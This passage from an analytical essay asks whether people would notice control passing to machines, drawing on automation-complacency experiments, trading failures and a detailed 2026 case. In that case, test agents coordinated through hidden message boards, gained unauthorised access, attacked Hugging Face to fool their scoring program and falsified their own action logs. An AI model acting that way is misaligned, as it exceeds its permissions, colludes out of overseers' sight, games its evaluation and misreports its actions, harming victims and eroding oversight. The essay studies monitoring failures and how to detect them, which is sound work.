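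People who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 among those who saw the temperature graph. They also thought the temperature had risen more, although they had seen no temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, reports an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), based on 799 people. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the lake graph would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the temperature graph about 61% of the time.

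The researchers repeated the experiment with 247 people and records from five real lakes, and got a similar result (7.8 compared with 6.7). They also added a trend line to the temperature graph, in case people had overlooked the rise, but the lake graph still had more effect.

Part of the reason seems to be that yes-or-no data create an illusion of sudden change. In another experiment, with 398 people, researchers generated lake and temperature graphs with a steady rate of change. Of the people who saw a lake graph, 73% thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw a temperature graph. People who thought they saw a shift also gave higher ratings for the effect of climate change.

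Liu and colleagues built a statistical model to explain the illusion. For each year, it calculates the probability that the data switched there from one stable pattern to another:

P(switch in year *i* | data) ∝ P(data | switch in year *i*) × P(switch in year *i*).

With temperatures, the model attributes much of a gradual rise to ordinary variation between winters. Yes-or-no data have no such variation to account for the trend, so the model tends to concentrate the probability of a switch on a few years. The researchers conclude that even an ideal reasoner would be prone to the illusion. But their model allows only for sudden switches, so it could not have identified a gradual trend as gradual. A reasoner who allowed for both sudden and gradual change might do better.

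Emotion could also explain some of the effect, because people may care more about losing a skating lake than about a few degrees. When the researchers replaced "froze" and "did not freeze" with neutral labels about a temperature threshold, the effect weakened for unclear trends but not for clear ones.

The experiments show that people see more change in yes-or-no data, but not that they judge it more accurately, because there was no correct rating out of 10. People who saw temperature graphs also noticed the trend, giving it an average of 6.6. Participants saw eighty years of data in one sitting, whereas someone living through those years would get one new point each winter and might get used to the missing ice.

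Even so, the method would be easy to try on a transfer of control. The share of an agency's decisions that people make might drift from 62% to 58% without anyone caring. A yearly test of whether the agency could work for a day without the machine would give a yes-or-no result, and the first "no" after ten years of "yes" would be hard to miss. That result might also exaggerate how suddenly the agency had lost the ability, but this is a smaller fault if people would otherwise ignore the change.

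### Checking a machine that is usually right

Automation complacency is a different problem, because the person has the necessary information but doesn't look at it. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) studied this in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, using 24 adults and a simple flight simulation. Participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected their faults. When the computer missed a fault, the participant had ten seconds to notice it on the gauge and press a key.

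Each ten-minute period included 16 faults. For one group, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 faults in every period for half of these people, and nine for the other half. For the second group, the number it caught alternated between 14 and nine. The researchers told everyone that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed.

The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. In every later period, people whose computer varied in reliability caught significantly more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate soon rose above 80%, while the rate stayed low for people whose computer had constant reliability. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring, as if it had broken down. The people used to constant reliability improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

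People supervising a constant computer that missed seven faults out of 16 did not do significantly better than those whose computer missed two. The subgroups were small, so the experiment could have failed to detect a modest difference. But the result suggests that people relax when a machine is consistent, even if it performs poorly. The researchers had expected something like this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly encounter a device in the same way form an early, fixed impression of it.

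Any fault that participants missed corrected itself after ten seconds, so they saw no consequence of missing it, which may have made matters worse. Many real supervisors are in the same position, such as a clerk who approves a fraudulent invoice and may never find out.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in a similar simulation. Some of them may also have been in the 1992 report, so the two papers may not be independent. People whose automation had constant reliability did substantially worse after about 20 minutes. But when participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

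That exception matters a great deal for the third premise. People with nothing else to do could supervise a machine well, at least for the length of an experiment, but their attention failed when they had other work. Firms usually adopt automation so that employees can do other work, so adopting it often creates the conditions for complacency.

The experiments also suggest ways to restore checking. Every participant had been given a warning and some practice, and these were not enough. Varying the machine's reliability helped, though few firms would deliberately make a machine worse. A bank could get a similar effect by mixing invented bad loan applications with the real ones and telling staff afterwards which ones they had missed. It could also have staff do the work themselves at intervals. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 24 young adults switched every ten minutes between doing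 a task themselves and leaving it to the computer. They showed no lasting loss of performance when they took the task back.

In that experiment the researchers also planted small irregularities in the automated tasks, such as a drifting target. People reported noticing about half of them in the joystick task, 40% in the gauge-monitoring task and a quarter in the fuel-management task. People were not trying very hard to spot the irregularities, because the researchers deliberately asked about them only occasionally.

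Office workers might catch more errors than the volunteers in the flight simulation, who had no career to lose and no colleague to ask. But they might also catch fewer, because the volunteers used the machine for only two hours and it failed often. If a program made one mistake in every 1,000 invoices, a clerk who reviewed 50 a day would see an error about once a month. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could matter even with automation that is between 99% and 100% reliable, but the researchers did not test such a machine. A clerk who does check must also be able to recognise an error, and that skill can fade, as may have happened to the Polish endoscopists.

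### Conversations with an AI assistant

It is much harder to say when an AI assistant is wrong about whether someone should leave a husband or whether a neighbour is spying on them than to say whether a gauge is in range. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. For *Who's in Charge?*, its researchers and two outside academics analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week of December 2025.

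They looked for three kinds of risk, and graded each as none, mild, moderate or severe:

- Reality distortion is the risk that a user will come to believe something false. In a severe case, the assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgment distortion is the risk that the assistant's moral views will replace the user's own. In a severe case, the user trusts nobody else's ethical guidance.
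- Action distortion is the risk that a user will act against his own values because he has left the decision to the assistant. In a severe case, he does this across many parts of his life.

A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model graded the rest. It also summarised groups of similar conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private exchanges.

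Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

These figures describe what could have happened to users. The researchers also looked for signs that it did happen, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. About one conversation in 2,100 showed that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and about one in 5,600 showed that a user had acted against their own values. Both rates are probably underestimates, because users who regret sending a message may not tell the assistant, and users who never realise they were misled can't report it.

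User ratings are more relevant to noticing. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs, but the share was well below average where users had acted against their values.

This difference may depend on whether the consequences showed users their mistake. Some users sent an ex-partner a message the assistant had written, got a bad reaction, and wrote that the message wasn't really them. Someone who now believes that his colleagues are following him gets no such correction, and each odd coincidence seems to confirm the belief. Users who got a bad reaction tended to notice that something was wrong, but most of those with uncorrected beliefs kept them. This is about as close as the evidence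 comes to Žižek's suspicion that people can experience a loss of freedom as freedom, though it concerns a small minority of users and their private lives.

Users typically asked Claude for a verdict or a script, accepted what it gave them, and rarely pushed back. In conversations with a risk of reality distortion, few users tested what Claude told them, and in most of these conversations the distortion grew as the exchange continued. Among conversations that users rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk of distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, but users may have come to trust Claude more, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

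The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise, and several features of the method limit its precision. The larger model's grades were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-step scale, random grades would be that close between half and three-quarters of the time. Errors matter most for rare events. If the model wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would account for about two-thirds of the reported rate of severe reality distortion. The initial filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations that mattered.

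Anthropic had obvious conflicts of interest in studying its own product. It decided what to measure and whether to publish it, and it used Claude to grade Claude, so the grader might share the assistant's blind spots. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same conversations, because those are private. In the study's favour, nobody outside the company could have examined so many real conversations, and some of the findings are unwelcome to a business that relies on satisfied users. The researchers also published their instructions to the grading model so that other companies can try the same method. The two outside academics on the team, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, which gave them a reason to look hard for a problem that Anthropic had a reason to play down.

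The study is good evidence that some people defer to an AI assistant in ways they don't recognise as harmful, and that immediate ratings won't reveal this. It can't show how common this is over a lifetime, because it treats each conversation separately. On a given day, a user who lets Claude write one difficult letter might look the same as one who asks it about everything each morning. The study also can't show what happened after the conversation ended, when a relative or friend may have told the user he was being unreasonable.

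### More than one observer

The sister is important, because each person in these experiments worked alone and a society has millions of observers. Suppose that each has a 14% chance of seeing a change, the estimate for gradual colour changes, and that their chances are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* people sees it is

1 − 0.86^*n*.

The chance that at least one observer notices is 53% with five observers and 95% with 20. On this calculation, a transfer that nobody noticed would be almost impossible.

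But people often miss the same things. When the photographs switched directly, the nine observers missed only 8% of the colour changes on average. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all nine missing any particular change would have been less than one in a billion. Yet all nine missed one of the 64 colour changes. It was small, with little difference in contrast, so it was hard for everyone to see, and adding more people like them would have helped very little.

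A group of observers is more likely to notice slow change or machine error if its members differ from one another. A newcomer from a cooler county has a different idea of a normal summer, and a retired clerk remembers how the office worked without the program. An auditor who only reviews the program's decisions is closer to the people who had only the gauges to watch. But a million people who get their news from the same few AI assistants might all miss whatever those assistants leave out.

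Even then, the person who notices has to persuade others, as Kuno failed to persuade his mother. In bystander experiments, people who see signs of an emergency are less likely to react when those around them stay calm. A clerk who suspects that the program now runs the office may see everyone else working as usual and decide she must be mistaken.

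## How quickly unauthorised machine activity has been noticed

Psychology experiments leave out much of what helps a real organisation notice that a machine is misbehaving, such as alarms, logs and angry customers. Recorded incidents include these signals, and some have dates precise enough to show how long people took to notice. People can see a warning long before they recognise what it means, as when a driver hears a rattle for weeks before learning that a wheel is loose.

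### Two trading failures

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, jointly traced the start to 2:32 pm, when an investment firm launched a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast-trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly with one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster still. The fall spread to individual shares, a few of which sold for a penny.

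Traders watched prices fall on their screens, and many firms withdrew from the market. At 2:45:28 pm, a little over 13 minutes after the sale began, the futures exchange's software automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

Finding the cause took much longer. The regulators published their full report on 30 September, 147 days after the crash. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with market manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash, though economists dispute how large a part his trading played.

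Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost control of its software on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed a new trading program on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained an obsolete function. When the market opened at 9:30 am, that server began sending unintended orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million.

According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails, starting at about 8:01 am, that mentioned an error in the obsolete function. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight therefore had the information it needed 89 minutes before it began losing money. Once the losses began, staff misjudged the cause and made the problem worse by removing the new program from the seven servers where it was working.

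Both failures cost somebody a fortune within minutes, so people were bound to look. They provide little evidence of how soon anyone would notice a change that made money for everyone involved.

### Notes between agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether agents can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone and without free access to the internet, but the agents got software packages from a shared store.

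According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' messages began two months earlier, in a separate training run. On 12 May, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and over time added their own. People at OpenAI then had several chances to intervene.

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the notes, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
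- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
- Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the store crashed it. The next day, responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, replaced it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

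On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. OpenAI says that when it replaced the store, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the first board or its significance, although responders had identified that board more than a week earlier.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI both missing warnings and failing to act on them, though only missing a warning is strictly a failure to notice. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Somebody at the company saw the notes about 14 days after the first one, and by 27 June the responders knew roughly what the agents were doing but did not recognise how serious it was. The seriousness may be especially hard to recognise during a hacking test, because agents that probe a network there look much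 like agents doing their job.

### How 700 agents joined an attack

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined what the agents did next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs that began on 8 July and mistakenly gave some of them impossible tasks. Many of those agents looked for ways to cheat, and one started the new message board to ask for help.

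Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over 1,000 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or over 500 an hour. A person spending ten seconds on each would need nearly five working weeks to review them all, so people could supervise such a conversation only by sampling it or using software.

One agent coordinated the work by sending out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of these on to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents used words such as HOLD and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, but they sometimes still came into conflict. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and the coordinator appointed recruiters to persuade others to do the same.

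The agents mainly wanted to fool the program that scored the test, and Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how that program worked. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face inferred a simpler motive, that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Once two agents had shown that they could extract data from Hugging Face, hundreds dropped other projects and joined in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period took part, and about 700 did in total. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

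If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents at OpenAI used the board. But those that found it quickly joined whatever the others were doing, and OpenAI had not planned for them to meet.

The case also shows that the records thought to make machines easier to supervise than people can be unreliable. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records examined contained some falsified entries. These falsifications were small and, in the cases the investigators saw, were meant to mislead the scoring program rather than people, though they could still mislead a human reader. The agents showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, which helped the investigators follow what had happened.

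### Who traced the attack, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, the company reported that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. If "this week" began on Monday, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion between about 43 and 58 hours after the first extraction.

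Most of that time fell on a weekend. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools had produced signals, but nobody connected them in time or gave them enough priority. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, adds that the early probes were each too minor to trigger an escalation. The SANS writer helped write a post-mortem that Hugging Face's responders reviewed. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

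A language model that sorts security alerts helped the company notice the attack, and other AI tools then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. But the first models the team tried refused much of the work because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that these models were Anthropic's, and that the team switched to a Chinese model it could run itself. To see what the attacking machines were doing, people therefore depended on other AI systems and on the rules those systems' developers had given them.

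On 16 July, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI yet knew whose model was behind the attack. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an automated alert notified OpenAI of unusual activity on its internal systems, and about five and a half hours later it began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because an attacker had used them. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

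*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report of 24 July by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, dates the first contact to on or around 20 July, while OpenAI's report gives 17 July. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not say what they were. On either account, OpenAI traced the attack to its agents only after the victim had made it public.

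An alert about a separate set of actions against OpenAI's own systems led the company to the answer. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to find it. Hugging Face would probably have helped OpenAI find it eventually, since its investigation had uncovered the network name of OpenAI's package store.

The table below gives delays in brackets, counted from the start of each case. The trading times are New York times.

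| Case | Start | First noticed | By whom | Disclosed | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | 6 May 2010, 2:32 pm | Within minutes | Traders | Same day | Pause at 2:45 pm (13 minutes) |
| Knight Capital | 1 August 2012, 9:30 am | Within minutes, after unread warnings | Traders and Knight's staff | Same day | About 10:15 am (45 minutes) |
| Message boards at OpenAI | 12 May 2026 | About 26 May (14 days) | An OpenAI team | 5 August (85 days) | 5 July, then finally 20 July (69 days) |
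| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July (at most 2.4 days) | Hugging Face | 16 July (5 days) | 13 July (2.4 days) |
| OpenAI's role in the intrusion | 11 July 2026 | 20 July (9 days) | OpenAI, with help from Hugging Face | 21 July (10 days) | As above |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | – | – | Government told 10 September (84 days) | – |
| Gemini incident | May 2026 | – | – | Confirmed in September (3 to 5 months) | – |

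For the last two cases, which involved the website of Australia's public health insurance scheme and Google's Gemini AI, the dates show only when the incidents became public, not when anyone first noticed them. A three-month gap could mean that a developer took three months to notice an incident, or that it noticed on the first day and took three months to decide whom to tell. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had intruded on outside systems during tests. The distinction matters because an organisation can choose to disclose incidents sooner, but may need better monitoring to notice them sooner.

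### How far to trust the dates

Most of the dates for events inside OpenAI come from the company itself, which has a reputation to protect. Wijk and colleagues worked at its offices for six days and took no payment from it. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted records but could remove non-public information from what they published. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the warnings in May and OpenAI's own response fell outside their main investigation.

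Hugging Face's account of its defence is also self-reported, but it broadly agrees with OpenAI's on when the intrusion happened. Several of OpenAI's admissions are embarrassing, which makes them easier to believe. METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents that would look for root causes as well as basic facts. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Two regulators took nearly five months to investigate the Flash Crash.

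OpenAI also claims that a system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI is making the claim in hindsight and wants to show it has fixed the problem. An alert also might not have stopped the break-in, because staff received one on 27 June and let the run continue.

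### Reasons for comfort and for worry

These cases offer a good deal of support for doubting the third premise. The trading failures were obvious within minutes. Hugging Face took less than three days to catch a kind of attack it had never faced before, and the only customer content the agents reached was five data sets apparently connected with cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's responders could switch the test off once they understood the alert of 19 July. People did not permanently lose control in any of the trading or Hugging Face cases, so they noticed the activity well before any point of no return.

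People who think control could pass unnoticed can cite the events at OpenAI. The company built the agents, owned the computers and had monitoring in place, yet it traced the break-in nine days after it began and seven days after it ended. The agents had crashed a shared service two weeks before OpenAI's responders stopped the runs, and a group that caused less obvious disruption might have gone on for longer.

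The attack was still doing damage but already fading when Hugging Face shut it out, so "found and stopped" also gives people slightly too much credit. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had simply ended, including those of every main coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity against Hugging Face had dropped sharply. Daily counts from noze show the same decline, from 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July.

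The incident continued inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. If an organisation treats the first shutdown as the end of an incident and stops looking, it may miss activity that continues.

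I would not put much weight on the difference between two days and nine. But Hugging Face was looking for intruders, while OpenAI was looking at a test it had started itself and had reason to regard as normal.

### Incidents that nobody has recorded

People know about every incident in the table because an incident can be listed only after somebody notices it. This selection effect means that we can't use the table to estimate what share of all incidents went unnoticed. For example, if a researcher lists eight incidents, the true total would be about ten if people notice 80% of incidents, but about 100 if they notice 8%.

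Recorded delays are also biased, because a list can include only incidents that people have already noticed. If 100 incidents happened on 1 June 2026, and people noticed half of them after a day and the other half after a year, a list compiled that October would include only the first 50. Their average delay would be one day, while the average for all 100 would be 183 days.

There is some evidence that some unauthorised activity goes unrecorded. When OpenAI reconstructed the July attack, it found that agents had written files to Hugging Face's platform on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. It dated the first file that agents left in OpenAI's own package store to 20 April, more than a month before the internal team saw anything odd. According to noze, a simple search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the stolen credentials. A first look can miss most of an incident,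 even when people know it has happened and are examining it closely.

Large incidents are probably harder to miss than small ones. An attack that affects several companies leaves traces at each, and OpenAI and Hugging Face solved this incident by comparing what they had found. A transfer of control over a whole industry would affect far more organisations, but they would compare findings only if at least one thought something was wrong.

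One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face case was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A fall in the number of recorded incidents would be hard to interpret, because agents could have become either safer or better at avoiding notice.

In all these cases, machines also did something nobody had approved, which is what alarms and security teams are meant to detect. The claim about networks concerns steps that people accept. Hugging Face's software flagged the agents because their behaviour was unusual on its servers. If the company had used the same agents to run those servers and widened their permissions a little every month, the software might have had nothing to flag.

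## Whether it has already happened, and what could be measured

If an organisation can widen its machines' permissions without setting off an alarm, control may already have passed to machines somewhere without anyone knowing. George Dyson, the historian who revived Butler's argument, has come closest to saying that this has happened across much of the world.

### From collective intelligence to nobody at the controls

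In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), Dyson began with intelligence rather than control, writing that "all intelligence is collective". No single neuron is intelligent and no master plan directs a brain, so its intelligence must build up from many small accidents that turned out to be useful. Dyson thought intelligence could also arise across a network of computers without anyone designing it, because programs copy themselves from machine to machine, much as DNA copies itself in cells, and the ones that work survive.

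In this account, people are part of the network. Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?*, an article based on the book and an interview, quotes Dyson as saying that the Net wouldn't function for a minute without the people at their desks. He also told Salon that the arrival of many-celled life was "the end of freedom" for single cells and that people had now reached that stage, though whether this was good or bad depended on how one looked at it.

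After visiting Google, Dyson compared the company to a medieval cathedral under construction, where everyone carves a stone here or there while "some invisible architect" makes the pieces fit. Battelle (2005) quotes the passage in *Dyson on Google, AI, Print, Biology, and 12th Century Cathedrals*.

*Childhood's End* (Dyson, 2019), published on the website Edge, describes a loss of human control that nobody planned. Dyson argues that programmers controlled the machines when they wrote all the instructions, but then machines began to supply instructions to other machines. He says most people now spend most of their time following instructions from computers, and it is hard to find anyone in control.

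His main reason is that some systems have come to control what they were built to model. A live traffic map changes the traffic it describes, because drivers follow it. If enough of them do, Dyson argues, the map controls the traffic and the only model left is the traffic itself. In the same way, he argues, a search engine began as a map of human knowledge and now defines it, and a social network has become the web of friendships it set out to chart. He calls this analog computing, because the control lies in connections and continuous flows instead of in code that somebody could read.

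The traffic example supports part of this. Suppose a map sends 500 drivers down a quiet street to avoid a jam. When the street fills up, data from the drivers' phones shows this, and the map sends the next 500 somewhere else. Nobody chose where the traffic went. But the mapping company could program the map to avoid residential streets, and the city could close the street to through traffic. Dyson doesn't show that either has lost that power. In the same essay, he writes that new gatekeepers rule a growing part of the world by controlling the flow of information, which suggests that a few people have a good deal of control.

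The philosopher Peter Suber had found a similar weakness in the book. In *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, he praised Dyson's history but thought the thesis about collective intelligence lacked the detail to be more than suggestive. Dyson developed the thesis in short reflections at the ends of chapters, which Suber thought were not closely tied to the evidence. Suber allowed that a detailed case might not yet be possible, and he credited Dyson with making readers watch for clues.

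Heylighen (2007) gives a more detailed account in *The Global Superorganism*, which models global society as a living system whose control is distributed through markets. But describing how a network could regulate itself doesn't show whether people can still overrule it. To show that, Dyson or Heylighen would have to name something observable that would be different if people were still in charge.

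### When the absence of signs counts as a sign

*Childhood's End* makes such a test harder to find. Dyson writes that people find it "almost impossible to recognize" that these systems control much of the world, and that anyone who imagines an individual in control is mistaken. If a reader sees no sign of a transfer, a believer can therefore reply that this is what one would expect.

That answer makes the claim untestable, and some probability shows why. Let H be the claim that control has passed, and let S be some clear sign of it. Then

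P(H) = P(H | S) × P(S) + P(H | no S) × P(no S).

A person who looks for a sign that machines are in charge and doesn't see one can't consistently treat its absence as evidence that they are in charge. His confidence before looking is a weighted average of the confidence he would have after seeing the sign and after not seeing it, so if not seeing it made him more confident, seeing it would have to make him less confident.

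Suppose he starts with 10% confidence that control has passed. There is a 20% chance of a false alarm if it has not.

| Chance of a sign if control has passed | Confidence after a sign | Confidence after no sign |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 0% | 0% | 12% |

If there is a 60% chance that a transfer of control would produce a sign, looking for one is worthwhile whether or not it turns up. If the chance is 20%, looking is pointless, because a sign is just as likely without a transfer. An observer who finds no sign can become even two percentage points more confident that a transfer has happened only if he assumes that the machines suppress every sign, including false alarms.

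The claim that nobody has noticed a transfer is different from the claim that nobody could notice one by any method. The first can be tested by trying a new method. The reception of Dyson's essay also counts somewhat against it, since one headline that month announced that humanity's time was up and that AI might already control us. The journalist may have been wrong, and suspecting a transfer isn't the same as recognizing one, but the idea was public.

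### Kelly's four levels

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, had earlier tried to make a similar idea falsifiable. In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* (2008), he proposed that all the world's connected computers form one superorganism, as the bees in a hive do. He divided the claim into four levels, which he also saw as stages of development, and made a prediction for each.

| Level | What Kelly pointed to in 2008 | What he predicted |
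|---|---|---|
| Manufactured superorganism | A clear boundary, since a device is inside whenever it is online, and growth of about 66% a year | Further growth, with energy use per kilogram close to that of living things |
| Autonomous | Traffic patterns typical of systems with internal feedback | More such patterns within ten years, and traffic that increasingly manages itself |
| Autonomous and smart | Google had learned to spell, and large computing companies were gathering energy, money and talent | More languages, more of our money, and a system that is harder to turn off |
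| Autonomous, smart and conscious | Little beyond unexplained signals | An active map of itself that governs its behaviour |

Kelly suspected that the network had passed the first two levels and was entering the third. A critic can accept one of Kelly's levels, reject the next and say what would change his mind, which isn't possible with Dyson's essay.

Many of the predictions are too easy to satisfy, though. Computers now handle more languages than in 2008, but they would do so even with people in complete control. Kelly says the network looks for cheap energy as an animal would, but Google's managers approved the power plants and could have put them elsewhere. Of his predictions for a smart network, only "harder to turn off" bears directly on control, and he doesn't say how to measure it.

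At the conscious level, Kelly runs into Dyson's difficulty. He suggests that a global mind might think too slowly for people to detect. He also mentions a 2002 study of some 300 million packets, the small units in which data crosses the internet. The researchers could not explain about 5% of the malformed packets. Kelly wonders whether these could be signals created by the network itself, but unexplained errors could have many other causes.

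But Kelly also writes that long before a global intelligence could hide, it would be a "fragile baby" with only a glimmer of intelligence. If he is right, the early part of a transfer should leave traces that people could find if they had started measuring by then.

### Counting what machines do and testing what people can do

Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure gradual disempowerment. In the economy, they would track AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, they would track how much popular content AI produces and how many people have close relationships with it. Their political measures include AI's role in courts and policymaking, whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes, and the complexity of new laws, as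 a rough guide to whether people can understand them.

They would also look for links between these areas, such as AI companies' growing use of AI in lobbying. They expect that prosperity could mask the change, so a government that watched only economic growth could miss it.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of these measures lack a reference point. If AI's share of output reached 15%, nobody could say whether that was dangerous, because no country has lost control in this way. They also leave open how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Measures of a single function, such as the allocation of public flats by a machine in a hypothetical large city's housing office, avoid some of these problems.

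The share of decisions the machine makes is the easiest figure to collect, but someone has to settle what counts as a decision. If the machine ranks applicants for a flat and an official always picks the top name, the official has formally made every decision. Anthropic faced this problem when it sorted uses of Claude into those where AI worked with a person (57%) and those where it performed the task directly (43%). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls the distinction "subtle" in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). A plain count also gives the allocation of one flat the same weight as the rule that decides who may apply.

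The office could count how often officials overrule the machine, but it should also check whether their decisions stand. Suppose they overrule 100 allocations a month, but the machine recalculates the list each night and restores 70 of its original choices. The office would report 100 corrections, of which only 30 changed who got a flat. Few corrections could mean that the machine is accurate or that officials are complacent. Planting errors and checking whether officials catch them would help to tell which.

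How long the office could run without the machine depends on more than the number of staff. If *D* applications arrive each day, staff can process *H* of them by hand, and the office can tolerate a backlog of *B*, it can last

*B* ÷ (*D* − *H*) days.

If an office receives 1,000 applications a day, can process 300 by hand and can tolerate a backlog of 7,000, it can last ten days without its machine. If the machine makes applying so easy that 2,000 applications arrive each day, the office can last only about four days, even though no staff have left or lost any skill. A drill with the machine switched off would test the estimate, and it might reveal that staff no longer have the passwords.

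Finally, the city could check whether outcomes still follow what people want by asking residents who should get flats first and comparing their answers with who gets them. A good match would not prove that people were still in control, because the machine might have produced the same result anyway, or residents might have learned their priorities from an AI that explains the policy to them. A better test would be to change the goal and see whether the outcome changes. For example, the council could put families first in half its districts, chosen at random. If families there got no more flats than families elsewhere, either the council's orders no longer work or those districts have no suitable flats, and an inspector could find out which.

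This test comes closest to measuring effective control, but it is also the most expensive, and few governments would willingly run it on a defence system. The other measures cost less and can warn that it may be time to run this test.

### What "leads" means at Anthropic

AI laboratories are the best-documented case, partly because they have started publishing figures about themselves. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic released an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement.

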